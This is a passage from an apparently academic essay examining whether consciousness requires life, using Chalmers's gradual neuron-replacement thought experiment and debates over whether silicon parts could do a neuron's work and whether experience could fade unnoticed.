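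Surgeons could also replace the body first. Pruss imagines losing everything outside the brain piece by piece, with pumps to supply blood and with cameras and microphones in place of eyes and ears. He thinks someone could stay conscious throughout, though he finds it somewhat plausible that we would fade into unconsciousness if the replacement continued into the brain. He concludes that a human animal could survive with only its brain left. The organism version can accept this only if a living brain on its own still counts as an organism. One reason to doubt that it does, given in Hermida's *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism* (2023), is that a living organism regulates its own internal conditions, which a cerebrum alone cannot do. But the cerebrum is only the upper part of the brain, and a whole brain might regulate itself better. Seth mentions cerebral organoids, small pieces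 of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, as a test case for whether biological consciousness needs a body.

### Whether an organism can survive inorganic replacement

Philosophers have discussed this kind of replacement in the dispute over animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal. They usually ask whether a person would still exist after inorganic parts had replaced the organic ones. A life-based theory also raises the question of whether the survivor would still be alive.

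Olson thinks we could not survive the replacement of our living tissue with inorganic parts. In *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View* (2009), S. Matthew Liao replies that someone who believes we are organisms need not accept this. Familiar organisms contain carbon compounds, but Liao sees no reason why all organisms must. A reader who commented on Liao's abstract asked whether an organic body and the inorganic device controlling it would share the energy that keeps them working. The reader suggested that if the device sustained the flesh but the flesh did nothing for the device, the result might be an inorganic organism with an organic covering, like the cyborg in the *Terminator* films.

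In *Animalism with Psychology*, Robert Francescotti assumes that an organism must be at least largely organic, and looks for a way to reconcile animalism with the intuition that we could survive gradual replacement. He discusses Langford's proposal that a person can persist through either biological or psychological continuity, which means that we are animals now but could survive as non-animals. Madden proposes instead that a human animal persists as long as it keeps enough of the capacities typical of its kind. His list includes digesting and fighting infection, as well as planning, remembering and blocking light.

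Neither proposal gives a life-based theorist reason to think that a person would still be conscious after complete replacement. Langford's survivor is no longer an animal, and Madden's might plan and remember without any metabolism. If experience requires life, a person could survive in either way and never feel anything again. Liao's position is more promising, but only if the inorganic survivor does what living things do.

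### Whether being alive comes in degrees

If life came in degrees, experience might weaken along with it. In the enactive literature, Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) treats autopoiesis as all-or-nothing, since a system either goes on producing itself or falls apart. Adaptivity, the ability to register and counteract a drift towards breakdown, does come in degrees, because an organism can cope with illness or stress well or badly. But a patient with a fever is no less alive than a healthy person, so degrees of adaptivity are not degrees of life. They matter to the replacement series only if the strength of experience depends on how well an organism regulates itself.

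Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno argue that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the organism's activity but still integrated into the whole, and that more complex behaviour requires a nervous system. They do not apply this idea to silicon brains, but a defender of the organism version could use it to argue that chips might regulate while the living body metabolizes.

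Godfrey-Smith treats life as a cluster of activities, with metabolism on one side and reproduction and evolution on the other, and sees no point in asking whether a system needs both to be alive. One of his examples is *Carsonella*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of sap-sucking insects. It has only 182 genes and lacks the genes for making membranes and controlling cell division. He suggests it is better seen as part of the insect's cell than as an organism.

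In the standard series, each neuron is either alive or gone, and only the proportion of living neurons changes gradually. Borderline cases like *Carsonella* would arise if surgeons instead replaced each neuron piece by piece. A neuron with an artificial membrane and natural genes might be just as hard to classify, so it could be unclear whether the neuron still contributed to consciousness under the cell version.

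### Why the turnover of molecules is different

The body constantly replaces its own material, and few people think this threatens experience. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that few atoms remain part of a human being for long. He accepts that a material thing can change all its parts, as long as it does not change them all at once. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Olson quotes, infers that only a pattern persists, like the pattern water makes rushing past rocks in a stream. If Kurzweil is right, silicon might seem able to carry on the pattern as well as new molecules do.

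A life-based theorist can reply that turnover is part of being alive. When a protein in a neuron wears out, the neuron breaks it down and builds another, using its own genes and energy supply. The new protein comes from the network of processes that it then helps to maintain. By contrast, a factory makes the chip, a surgeon installs it and an outside source powers it. If the chip fails, the cells around it cannot make another. The theorist can therefore agree with Kurzweil that a pattern persists through turnover, but add that it is a pattern of self-production in which the chip does not take part.

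Jaeger makes a similar point about the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about replacing a ship's planks one by one. Carpenters make the planks separately and can fit them while the ship is in dry dock, whereas cells make themselves and an organism has to keep working throughout any repair.

A replacement part belongs to the living body if it joins in the body's self-maintenance once it is in place, even if it comes from outside. Tollefsen contrasts a grafted hand, which becomes part of the body's life, with a hand of plastic and metal, which does not. If surgeons replaced every neuron with a living one from a laboratory, life-based theories would give no reason to expect any loss of experience.

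### Replacement parts that maintain themselves

Several possible replacements fall between an ordinary chip and a living neuron. One is a chip that runs on sugar from the blood. Because the body would nourish it, it would not be a prosthesis by Pruss's definition, though he leaves open whether it would be part of the body. It still would not make its own parts. Another device might monitor its own temperature and energy and correct any drift. Seth allows that robots could regulate themselves this way, but says this would not be autopoiesis.

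A third device would take materials from the blood, build its own components and boundary, and send the same signals as the neuron it replaced. Seth, Thompson and Godfrey-Smith do not tie life to particular materials, so none of them need object in principle to a series of replacements that used such devices. On his 2016 view, Godfrey-Smith would require only that the devices reproduce living activity in enough detail. The five claims no longer conflict in this case, because the series ends with a living system and the first claim concerns only systems with no living tissue. Searle and Block could still object if the devices lacked the neurobiology or the chemical signalling that they think experience may need.

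The organism version also requires the artificial cells to exchange signals that help build the body and keep it running. Otherwise, a brain of 86 billion self-maintaining parts might be only a colony in which each part maintains only itself. Godfrey-Smith points out that much of the signalling between cells in real animals serves to build and maintain the body. Nobody has built such cells from scratch. Seth says that synthetic biology comes closest, but that it has so far modified existing cells instead of creating new ones.

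In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, the mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner doubts that properties like these will remain unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, and some new chips rely on continuous processes and fine-grained timing. If self-maintenance proves useful, engineers may build that in too. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) gives another reason for doubt. It argues that autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up the same reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis without being alive.

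Kleiner concludes that biological naturalists face a dilemma. If they tie experience to a property that machines could share, they may have to count machines as alive too easily, but if they pick only properties that machines currently lack, they will have to revise their theory whenever engineers build machines with those properties. In the replacement series, a theory that required only that a system minimize prediction error might allow ordinary chips to preserve experience, which would bring it close to Chalmers's position. A theory that required full self-production would exclude those chips but accept parts that rebuilt themselves. Seth can accept that second result, but it would be a bigger problem for him if "alive" came to cover any device with a few lifelike features.

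Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. He first generalizes functionalism into the claim that being able to feel pain consists in having an organization that some formal description captures, using any kind of mathematics. Biological naturalism is then the claim that no formal description can capture what being able to feel pain consists in. This would exclude artificial systems from consciousness to the extent that building them requires a formal description. But it does not predict what happens to experience in a brain that is half silicon, because it does not identify what a person loses when a chip replaces a living cell.

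## Can a part that is not alive do everything a neuron does?

Claim 2 is that the laws of nature allow silicon parts to take over the work of neurons, step by step, while the brain's functional organization stays the same. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt this because a neuron does far more than pass on electrical signals, and perhaps only something very like a neuron could do all of it. If they are right, Joe could not exist, and life-based theorists need not explain what he experiences.

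### How exact the copy has to be

Chalmers's scenario relies on a perfect functional duplicate, an idea that Godfrey-Smith thinks does not really make sense. Two systems that match when we describe what they do coarsely may differ when we describe it more finely. His simplest example is timing. We say that two computers run the same word processor even if one runs it faster, but in a brain it can matter how long a process takes and whether two processes happen together. If a silicon part responds a millisecond late, Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a bad question whether it still does "the same thing". It does something similar, to some degree, just as raising an arm a second time is similar to the first even if the arm goes a millimetre higher.

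Chalmers requires only enough detail to fix a system's behavioural dispositions. Godfrey-Smith points out that behaviour, too, can be described more coarsely or more finely. Two people may both say "red" when they see a tomato, but at slightly different speeds and with different amounts of variation from one occasion to the next. The requirement therefore doesn't determine how detailed the copy must be unless it also specifies how closely the behaviour has to match.

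He then argues that the small differences accumulate. As chips replace more neurons, the system's inner workings and the person's behaviour both change more, and nothing guarantees that experience stays the same. He expects experience to change a little at first and a lot later, perhaps by fading. He thinks the many internal differences between living tissue and chips cause the changes in both behaviour and experience, and that the changes in behaviour do not themselves cause the changes in experience.

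This removes much of what made Joe's case strange. Joe was supposed to think, remember and speak exactly as before while his experience alone faded. If his thinking and speech change as well, the fading is no stranger than what happens when someone falls asleep.

But the reply works only if the differences are large enough to change what Joe believes or reports about his experience. Suppose the chips together make his answers five milliseconds late. He still calls the uniforms bright and complains of a throbbing headache, and if his experience has faded, he is almost as badly mistaken as a perfect duplicate would be. Whether the differences would be large enough depends on what neurons do that chips cannot.

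### What a neuron does besides firing

The philosopher Rosa Cao, who influenced Godfrey-Smith's views, concludes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that very few materials could do what the brain does. Cao argues that over the past forty years, neuroscience has replaced a common simplified picture of the neuron with a much richer one. The simplified neuron, which a chip could easily copy, adds up its inputs and either fires or stays silent, while everything else in the brain keeps it running.

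One of her examples is nitric oxide. Most signalling chemicals cross a synapse and act on receptors on the surface of the next cell. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes, so it spreads in all directions and acts on structures inside other cells, whether or not a synapse connects them to its source. Seth says that a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. He adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain.

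The digital connections between neighbouring chips in Chalmers's series make this harder. Nitric oxide from the original neurons would also have reached living cells some distance away. The chips would have to calculate how the gas would have spread through the tissue and then produce the right effect inside each of those cells.

A second difficulty is ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane through which charged atoms flow. This flow determines whether an electrical pulse travels along the cell. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), say that a cell's membrane has tens of thousands of channels, with different sensitivities to different chemicals. The lengths of the neuron's branches also affect how fast signals travel. Cao notes that a single branch can sometimes produce local pulses and release chemical signals of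 its own, with hardly any effect on the rest of the cell. A chip that fired whenever the whole neuron would have fired could therefore still have the wrong effects on its neighbours.

Many signals cause no immediate firing but change how the neuron will respond later. Cao therefore counts a neuron's changes to its own internal state as part of its output. A chip that copied a neuron perfectly on Monday but was not changed by Monday's signals would respond on Tuesday as the neuron would have responded a day earlier. To stay accurate, the chip must also copy the way the neuron's own activity alters its later responses. Godfrey-Smith points out that engineers normally design computers to change as little as possible through use, apart from changes that a program specifies. Cao accepts that a neuron's internal changes might not matter to a copy that had to last only a few hundred milliseconds,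 although even then a neuron may need them to adapt and stay stable.

Glial cells also take part in signalling. Astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells, regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Chalmers already allows surgeons to replace glial cells if they matter. But the brain's activity also depends on how much blood reaches each region and what chemicals that blood carries, so the surgeons would have to replace or imitate more than neurons and glia.

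Cao thinks we should expect this complexity from evolution, which reuses whatever is available. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between neurons and astrocytes. So does adenosine, which cells produce when they break ATP down. An engineer who wanted to replace adenosine might try the similar molecule guanosine, but neurons have receptors for guanosine too, and these have partly different effects. Cao uses the philosopher William Wimsatt's term "generative entrenchment" for the way later features come to depend on earlier accidents, with each dependency ruling out some of the alternatives.

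She illustrates the result with a green brain. The brain's pinkish-grey colour has no function, so nothing in its functional organization requires that colour. But probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain does, and if so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate. Similarly, a brain's material might matter to experience only through the functions it performs, yet living cells might be the only material that can perform them.

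Cao's argument is about copying a whole brain in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying particular abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer details matter there. She also discusses the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's observation that living systems keep working in much the same way despite constant disturbance, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. This counts somewhat against Cao's argument, because if the activity that matters is a large, stable pattern of this kind, a replacement might not need to copy every molecule. Cao agrees that descriptions of such patterns would be useful, but doubts that any would fit brains made of different materials.

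### Spikes that protect the cell

Signalling and metabolism may be particularly closely connected in the spikes, or electrical pulses, that neurons produce without any input. Neurons produce these spikes in sleeping and waking animals and in laboratory dishes, although every spike uses energy. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some of these spikes use up surplus energy that would otherwise poison the cell.

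Mitochondria make ATP from its spent form, ADP, using electrons that pass along a chain of proteins. When a neuron is not very active, it uses little ATP, so ADP runs short and the chain stalls. Electrons then escape and form reactive oxygen species, which are toxic in large amounts. Electrons also escape when energy demand is very high, so the level of reactive oxygen species is lowest at intermediate demand. Many cells can store surplus fuel, but mature neurons are not known to keep long-term reserves. A spike quickly relieves the stall because the cell must then spend ATP to restore its balance of ions, which supplies ADP and lets the electrons move again.

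Chintaluri and Vogels tested this idea in a series of computer models. They began by adding reactive oxygen to an existing model of a mitochondrion, and found that a spike lowered the level in an underused cell but raised it in an overworked one. They then gave a simple model neuron a "metabolic signal":

*M = R × (A − A₀)*

Here *R* is the level of reactive oxygen, *A* is the level of ATP, and *A₀* is a reference level of ATP, around which reactive oxygen is at its minimum. *M* is large and positive when the cell has too much ATP, and negative when it has too little. When *M* is above an upper threshold, the model neuron fires without input. When *M* is below a lower threshold, the neuron does not fire even when other neurons stimulate it. Depending on how much energy a spike and the cell's other activities use, the model produced anything from silence or single spikes to bursts and continuous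 firing.

They compared the theory with experiments on neurons that put fruit flies to sleep. When a fly goes without sleep, reactive oxygen builds up in these neurons and changes the behaviour of a potassium channel, and the neurons fire faster. A model with the same change also fired faster. Their largest simulation contained 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, each receiving signals from a random 2% of the network. When they switched off the outside input, activity died away and surplus energy built up until a few neurons fired. These set off others, and the network kept itself active in irregular avalanches like those recorded in real neural tissue.

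Most of this evidence is indirect. Researchers had seen reactive oxygen rise in other kinds of cells when energy demand was low, but not in neurons. Chintaluri and Vogels suggest testing the theory by silencing Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum that fire spontaneously. If it is right, reactive oxygen should rise in the silenced cells and more of them should die.

Seth concludes that a neuron's spiking cannot be separated from its metabolism. That may be true of neurons, but a chip has no mitochondria to protect. To fire when the neuron would have fired, the chip only has to track what the neuron's energy state would have been. The simulated network did this with one extra variable per cell, and the computer running it had no metabolism. A real neuron is bound to be more complicated, since Chintaluri and Vogels identify more than fifteen pathways by which its energy state could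 affect its ion channels. This gives the chip more to calculate, but does not show that the chip must be alive. A life-based theorist can insist that calculating a metabolism is different from having one, but this is not an objection to claim 2, because it allows that the chip does the neuron's work.

### Roles and the mechanisms that fill them

Block's article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025) distinguishes a causal role, the pattern of what causes what, from its realizer, the thing that does the causing. Block explained the distinction in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. For example, gears, electrical relays and electronic circuits are different mechanisms that can all fill the role of adding numbers. Block asks whether consciousness depends on the role alone or also on how the brain fills it. He knows of no evidence that favours either answer and gives each a probability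 of 50%.

Block cares about mechanisms more than materials. He thinks neurons that used different ions might be just as good if they worked in a similar way. His main candidate for a mechanism that matters is the brain's alternation between electrical and chemical signalling. He mentions comb jellies, jellyfish-like sea animals whose nervous system is almost entirely electrical during at least one stage of life. Block describes them as an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems became far more complex. He says the evidence about early animals is still changing, however.

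Godfrey-Smith suggests a practical reason for the alternation. Chemical synapses are easy to modify, so a purely electrical brain might be very fast but bad at learning. This would explain why complex animals have electrochemical brains. But as he says, it doesn't explain why the alternation should help produce experience.

Block's position can support two replies to the replacement argument. One is to deny claim 2. In an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, Block wrote that some of the ways neurons affect one another might be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. For example, some chemicals drift slowly through the fluid between cells, and some molecules pass directly between neurons through connections called gap junctions. Block then set these problems aside and supposed that the replacement was possible. His other reply, that the argument begs the question,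 would still apply to chips that did everything neurons do.

Role and realizer may not be separable. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* objects that whatever fills a role will itself be fulfilling roles. When we describe how a brain recognizes a face, the alternation between electrical and chemical signals is a mechanism. But it is also a pattern of cause and effect, which we could include in a more detailed description of the brain's functional organization. An all-electronic chip would then no longer be a functional duplicate, and Block's point would become much like Godfrey-Smith's point about levels of detail.

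A keynote abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) goes further and treats role and realizer as inextricably related in living, conscious beings. On that view, it is a mistake to ask which of the two determines consciousness. It would also be a mistake to imagine separating a neuron's role from the cell and transferring it to a chip. A life-based theorist who accepts the view therefore has a reason to reject claim 2.

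### Noise and near duplicates

Chalmers anticipated part of this objection in *The Conscious Mind*. Biological systems are noisy, so a neuron's response varies within a band of possibilities. If a chip's response falls within the same band, the neuron might have produced that response had the noise been different. Chalmers concludes that for duplicating our cognitive capacities "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

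After Chalmers raised this passage at his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith replied that the noise is one more way in which living systems function differently from artificial ones. He also thinks that comparing single responses misses the main problem. Neurons keep changing their responses because of their own activity and the biological processes around them, so small differences build up.

A chip could pass every test of a single response and still go wrong when many chips are connected. Suppose a neuron takes 20 milliseconds on average to respond, with a typical random variation of 2 milliseconds, and a chip takes 20.5 milliseconds with the same variation. Nobody could tell from one response which of them produced it. If a hundred such parts are connected in a chain, so that each triggers the next, the random variations partly cancel out and typically add up to 2 × √100 = 20 milliseconds. But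 the chips' extra half-millisecond adds up to 0.5 × 100 = 50 milliseconds, a longer delay than random variation would normally explain.

A defender of Chalmers can propose a better chip, whose responses match the neuron's in their average, their variation and the way they change with use. The person's life would not go exactly as it would have with the neurons, but chance could have produced the same kind of difference in an ordinary brain, where nobody thinks it threatens experience. Noise alone does not rule out this chip. Godfrey-Smith needs evidence that no lifeless part could match the neuron's statistics, including how they change over time.

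The noise reply also suggests a weaker version of claim 2, in which each brain in the series only has to stay within the original's normal range of variation, not duplicate it exactly. If the laws of nature permit such a series, the problem of Joe returns, because his brain is close enough to the original that he still describes the uniforms as being as bright as ever.

### Replacing parts smaller than a neuron

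If a chip can't do everything a neuron does, surgeons could replace smaller parts instead. Chalmers allows for a version of the experiment in which each step changes only a few molecules within a neuron. If nitric oxide acts on structures inside the cell, for instance, the surgeons can replace each structure separately with a part that responds to the gas as the original did.

But smaller parts are not necessarily easier to imitate. A silicon substitute for a single protein would have to attract the right molecules, change shape at the right speed and work among thousands of living components. It could instead calculate what the protein would have done, but Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. A computer with unlimited time and space might be able to run any such simulation, but Cao thinks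 the laws of nature may rule some out in the time and space actually available.

Speed matters because the brains in the middle of the series still contain living neurons, which work at their own pace. The silicon parts have to keep up with those neurons and with the basketball game, even though a slow brain could perhaps have slow experiences.

Chalmers objects that it would be arbitrary to limit organizational invariance to systems that replacement can turn into one another. This objection is less convincing against a life-based theory. If replacement can only turn one living system into another, or one lifeless system into another, the theorist can say that the limit is not arbitrary because it matches the boundary between living and lifeless systems.

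### What engineers have built

Engineers already build neuromorphic chips, which resemble nervous systems more closely than ordinary processors do. Seth notes that some of these chips have parts that communicate by spikes, which saves energy. Others use continuously varying signals, so their work depends more directly on the physical properties of their components. He thinks it plausible that the more brain-like a chip becomes in these ways, the fewer other materials could do the same work.

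But spikes are only one of the ways neurons affect one another, so a chip that produces them may still lack most of what a replacement would need. Some newer systems connect living neural networks to ordinary computer equipment, but they keep the neurons instead of replacing them.

Computer models have done better with single abilities. Cao accepts that models can now reproduce a species' typical responses, within a plausible margin of error, for a few quite sophisticated abilities.

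A model of one ability can succeed without doing everything a neuron does for its neighbours, glial cells and blood supply, so such successes do not show that claim 2 is true. Claim 2 concerns what the laws of nature allow, so the limits of present technology do not disprove it.

### How far the objection reaches

If no lifeless part could do a neuron's work, claim 2 is false and the other four claims can all be true. The replacement argument then gives life-based theorists no reason to change their minds. Organizational invariance can still be true, because it is only a conditional principle. Cao says her argument is compatible with it.

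It also does not follow that experience requires life. Godfrey-Smith says that his objection leaves open whether biological details matter, and he relies on separate evidence about brain rhythms to argue that they do. The difficulty of copying a brain may also have little to do with its being alive. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure electronic chips. Some configurations worked only because of where components sat relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on room temperature. These chips were hard to copy in the way Cao describes, although they had no metabolism.

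Something can also be conscious without being a functional duplicate of a human being. An octopus brain works very differently from ours, but few people would take that as proof that an octopus feels nothing. Pober and Schwitzgebel make this central to their argument. They agree with Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block that a chip probably could not replace a neuron, and grant that humanlike consciousness may need something very like human neurons. But they think some kind of consciousness can occur in very different materials. They call this substrate flexibility and treat it as a matter of degree. A cup, for example, can be made of glass or ceramic, but not of air.

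Their argument has three premises:

1. The universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of these species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

It follows that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

Pober and Schwitzgebel call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. The definition leaves open whether its members are conscious. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand such species would be only one per billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel regard this figure as extremely cautious, since a survey of scientific estimates found a median of more than one technological civilization per galaxy.

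For the second premise, Pober and Schwitzgebel count substrates as substantially different if they consist of different inorganic molecules or different organic building blocks. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but chemists estimate there are about 10⁵⁴ possible sets of amino acids using the same elements. Our set is close to the best available for some purposes, and a partial search found thousands of others that also do well. Life elsewhere might also use other elements. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus, silicon can form many more stable compounds than it can in water. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that silicon almost certainly couldn't replace carbon as the backbone of living molecules, but it might serve some of the functions that oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur serve in ours.

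The third premise rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they find evidence to the contrary, that the Earth has no favoured position in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel similarly assume that we are not privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings with respect to consciousness. If only 2% of those species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to belong to one of them, so they suppose that at least 20% are, or 200 out of a thousand. It would be a further coincidence if every conscious species shared our chemistry.

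This argument counts against the view that experience requires the particular chemicals found in animals on Earth. But all the examples Pober and Schwitzgebel use to support the second premise are possible forms of life, so Seth and Thompson, who do not tie life to carbon, could accept the whole argument and still hold that nothing lifeless has experiences.

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that present-day chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives us a reason to think they can. He considers this the sensible starting point for any material and does not base it on a requirement for metabolism or autopoiesis. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept consciousness in a variety of materials, we need a reason to exclude silicon chips. The reason might be that chips cannot support sophisticated enough behaviour, or that silicon has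 some other disadvantage. He thinks the failure of the replacement argument is at best very weak evidence for either.

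## Could experience fade without the person noticing?

If the laws of nature allow lifeless parts to take over the work of neurons, life-based theorists have to say what happens to experience as chips replace living tissue. On the milder cell version of the theory, every living neuron contributes a little to experience, so experience weakens gradually and no single chip ends a headache. But theorists who give this answer must accept that there could be someone like Joe, who is conscious and reasons well but is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Claim 4 rules out that possibility, so anyone who predicts fading has to reject Claim 4.

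### What Joe gets wrong

Joe is at the same basketball game as the person at the start of the series, but the uniforms that person sees as bright red look pale pink to him. The shouting crowd sounds like a distant rumble, and instead of a throbbing headache he has the mildest twinge. Chalmers allows that the fading might take another form, such as colours darkening almost to black. In any form, the experiences must become less vivid before they vanish. They must also lose fine distinctions, because experience would disappear suddenly if every distinction lasted until the end and then all vanished together. Several shades of red that look different to the person at the start look the same to Joe.

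Joe reports none of this. He calls the uniforms bright red and complains about the noise. If someone hands him cards in different shades of red, he sorts them as accurately as ever, because his brain still responds differently to different wavelengths. He also insists that he can see the differences. Nothing in his conversation suggests confusion or poor reasoning.

Chalmers contrasts Joe with familiar cases of weak experience, in which ability is reduced too. Someone who is falling asleep doesn't believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs have a poorer experience of colour than we do, and they are also worse at telling colours apart.

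A light that flickers between red and green 12 times a second looks yellow, so a viewer who has to name the colour would probably press a button marked "yellow". But the unconscious stages of vision register red and green. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Ned Block (2023) argues that if a mask kept the light out of awareness, any influence it still had would push the viewer towards a button marked "red and green". Losing a conscious perception can therefore change what someone with an ordinary brain does, whereas the chips in Joe's brain compensate so exactly that he presses the same button as before.

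### Why Joe can't notice

To notice that the colours had gone dull, Joe would have to compare them with a memory, or at least think that something was wrong. These are brain processes, and the scenario excludes them. Because the chips preserve the brain's functional organization, Joe's brain carries out only the processes that the original brain would have. The original person saw bright colours and never thought they looked dull, so nothing in Joe's brain amounts to that thought either. Asking him to look more carefully doesn't help, because he looks just as carefully as the original person would have and gives the same answer.

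This reasoning assumes that what people believe depends on how their brains are organized. Chalmers accepts this about belief, although he does not reduce experience to organization. Some philosophers hold instead that a belief about one's current experience contains the experience itself. On their view, Joe's thought "my experience is like this" is about pale pink, and it is true. But he also classes the experience as bright red and would bet money on it, so he is still mistaken about what kind of experience it is.

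### Searle's trapped patient

Searle imagined a patient who notices their experience shrinking but can't control what they say. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind," but hears their own voice say that they see a red object. If this is what would happen, claim 4 is not under threat, because the patient has true beliefs about the loss but can't express them.

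Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could carry these beliefs. The surviving neurons helped support the patient's usual beliefs, and they are still firing in the usual way. On Searle's view, the chips can't produce the new beliefs either, because silicon lacks the right causal powers. The only remaining possibilities are an interaction between neurons and chips that doesn't change what either does, or a mind independent of the brain.

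He adds that the patient's beliefs would have to change enormously. The trapped patient goes from enjoying a basketball game to feeling stuck in a horror film, with new desires and emotions to match. This is a much larger change than a few red experiences turning blue, which might seem just about plausible when silicon replaces neurons. If the same organization produced enjoyment in neurons but horror in a mixture of neurons and silicon, the rule connecting minds to brains would be quite arbitrary.

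This reply is convincing, and it applies to life-based theories as well as to Searle's. A neuron beside a perfect chip metabolizes just as it would beside another neuron, so a theorist who ties experience to metabolism cannot explain the patient's horror any better than Searle can. Anyone who believes in fading should therefore accept that the subject, like Joe, is mistaken and has no hidden knowledge of what is happening.

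### How well healthy people know their own experience

Chalmers claims only that conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately if they have the necessary concepts and are neither distracted nor irrational. He treats this as something we have learned from observation, and he accepts that Joe is conceivable. He is less troubled by Robot, the silicon duplicate at the end of the series, because if Robot has no experience, then in a sense nobody is there to be wrong.

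A stronger principle, that having an experience involves knowing about it or at least being in a position to know, would rule out Joe's case altogether. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls this luminosity and lists it among ten features that might be essential to consciousness. But he argues that we can't use introspection or analysis of the concept of consciousness to find out which of the ten are essential. So a defender of claim 4 needs evidence about how accurately people judge their own experiences.

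Schwitzgebel thinks people are often badly wrong about their own experience. Some say their experience at any moment is full of detail, including the feel of their shoes and everything at the edges of their vision. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. He doubts that their experiences differ so much, and concludes that at least one group is making a large mistake. The mistake is easy to make because anyone who checks whether they can feel their shoes immediately feels them, much as the refrigerator light is on whenever someone opens the door to look. However, these people disagree about experience outside their attention, while Joe is wrong about a headache he is complaining about.

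Block separates experience from what he calls access, the availability of information for reasoning, decision and speech. He told Carroll that simple animals might have experience with little or no access. His best-developed example is infants aged 6 to 11 months, who can tell colours apart almost as well as adults. Without special training, they don't use colour in reasoning tasks, although they use location and kinds of object in similar tasks. Block concludes that they experience colour without access to it. The infants are not a counterexample to Chalmers's premise, because they lack colour concepts and so have no mistaken beliefs about their colour experience.

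A theory by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme would be a bigger problem for Chalmers. According to Lamme, activity confined to the back of the brain can produce visual experience without the wider networks we use for reports. Mogensen points out that if this is right, healthy adults may have experiences they can't report. But they would then have more experience than they knew about, whereas Joe has less than he thinks.

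One experiment may show healthy people making a mistake like Joe's. Ian Phillips (2022), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, discusses Hakwan Lau and Richard Brown's interpretation of a 2011 study by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues. Volunteers looked for striped patterns, some in places they were attending to and some in places they were not. The experimenters adjusted the patterns so that people judged them equally well in both places, but people were more likely to say they had seen a pattern where they were not attending. Lau and Brown argue that people's experience in those places really did go beyond what the earlier stages of vision supplied. If they are wrong, healthy people sometimes overstate what they see, though far less than Joe, who does so even while attending carefully.

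### Changes that people miss

People can also miss large changes right in front of them. In *Failure to Detect Changes to People during a Real-World Interaction* (1998), Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians on a university campus and ask for directions. After 10 or 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter swapped places with the first behind the door. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed they were talking to someone else. In another version, both experimenters dressed as construction workers, and only 4 of 12 pedestrians noticed.

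Those pedestrians had no reason to expect a change, but in *To See or Not to See* (1997), Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark told viewers there would be one. They showed a photograph for about a quarter of a second, then a blank screen for less than a tenth of a second, then an altered version of the photograph, and kept repeating the cycle. Viewers often needed many cycles to find the difference, but they found it almost at once when the blank screens were removed.

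Schwitzgebel uses results like these against Chalmers's switching argument, described below, in which experience changes abruptly and the person doesn't notice. These results do less to make Joe believable, because the people in the experiments need not have been wrong about what they were experiencing at any moment. A pedestrian may have seen the second experimenter's face clearly and never compared it with the first. Viewers can see the difference between the two photographs once someone points it out, whereas nobody can get Joe to see that his reds are pale. The experiments show that people often fail to compare what they see now with what they saw before, which is not the mistake that claim 4 rules out.

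### Denial of blindness and of paralysis

Some neurological patients make mistakes as large as Joe's. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but believe they can see. The usual cause is damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, often from a stroke. The condition is rare, with only a few dozen published cases. Patients walk into furniture, describe things that aren't there, and blame their errors on poor light or the wrong glasses. Careful testing often suggests that at some level they know they are blind.

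Some of them may still have visual experience. Georg Goldenberg and colleagues (1995), in *Imagery without Perception*, described a patient who had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex but could still form visual images. They suggested that she mistook the images for sight. If so, she was right that she was having some kind of visual experience, though wrong about the room in front of her.

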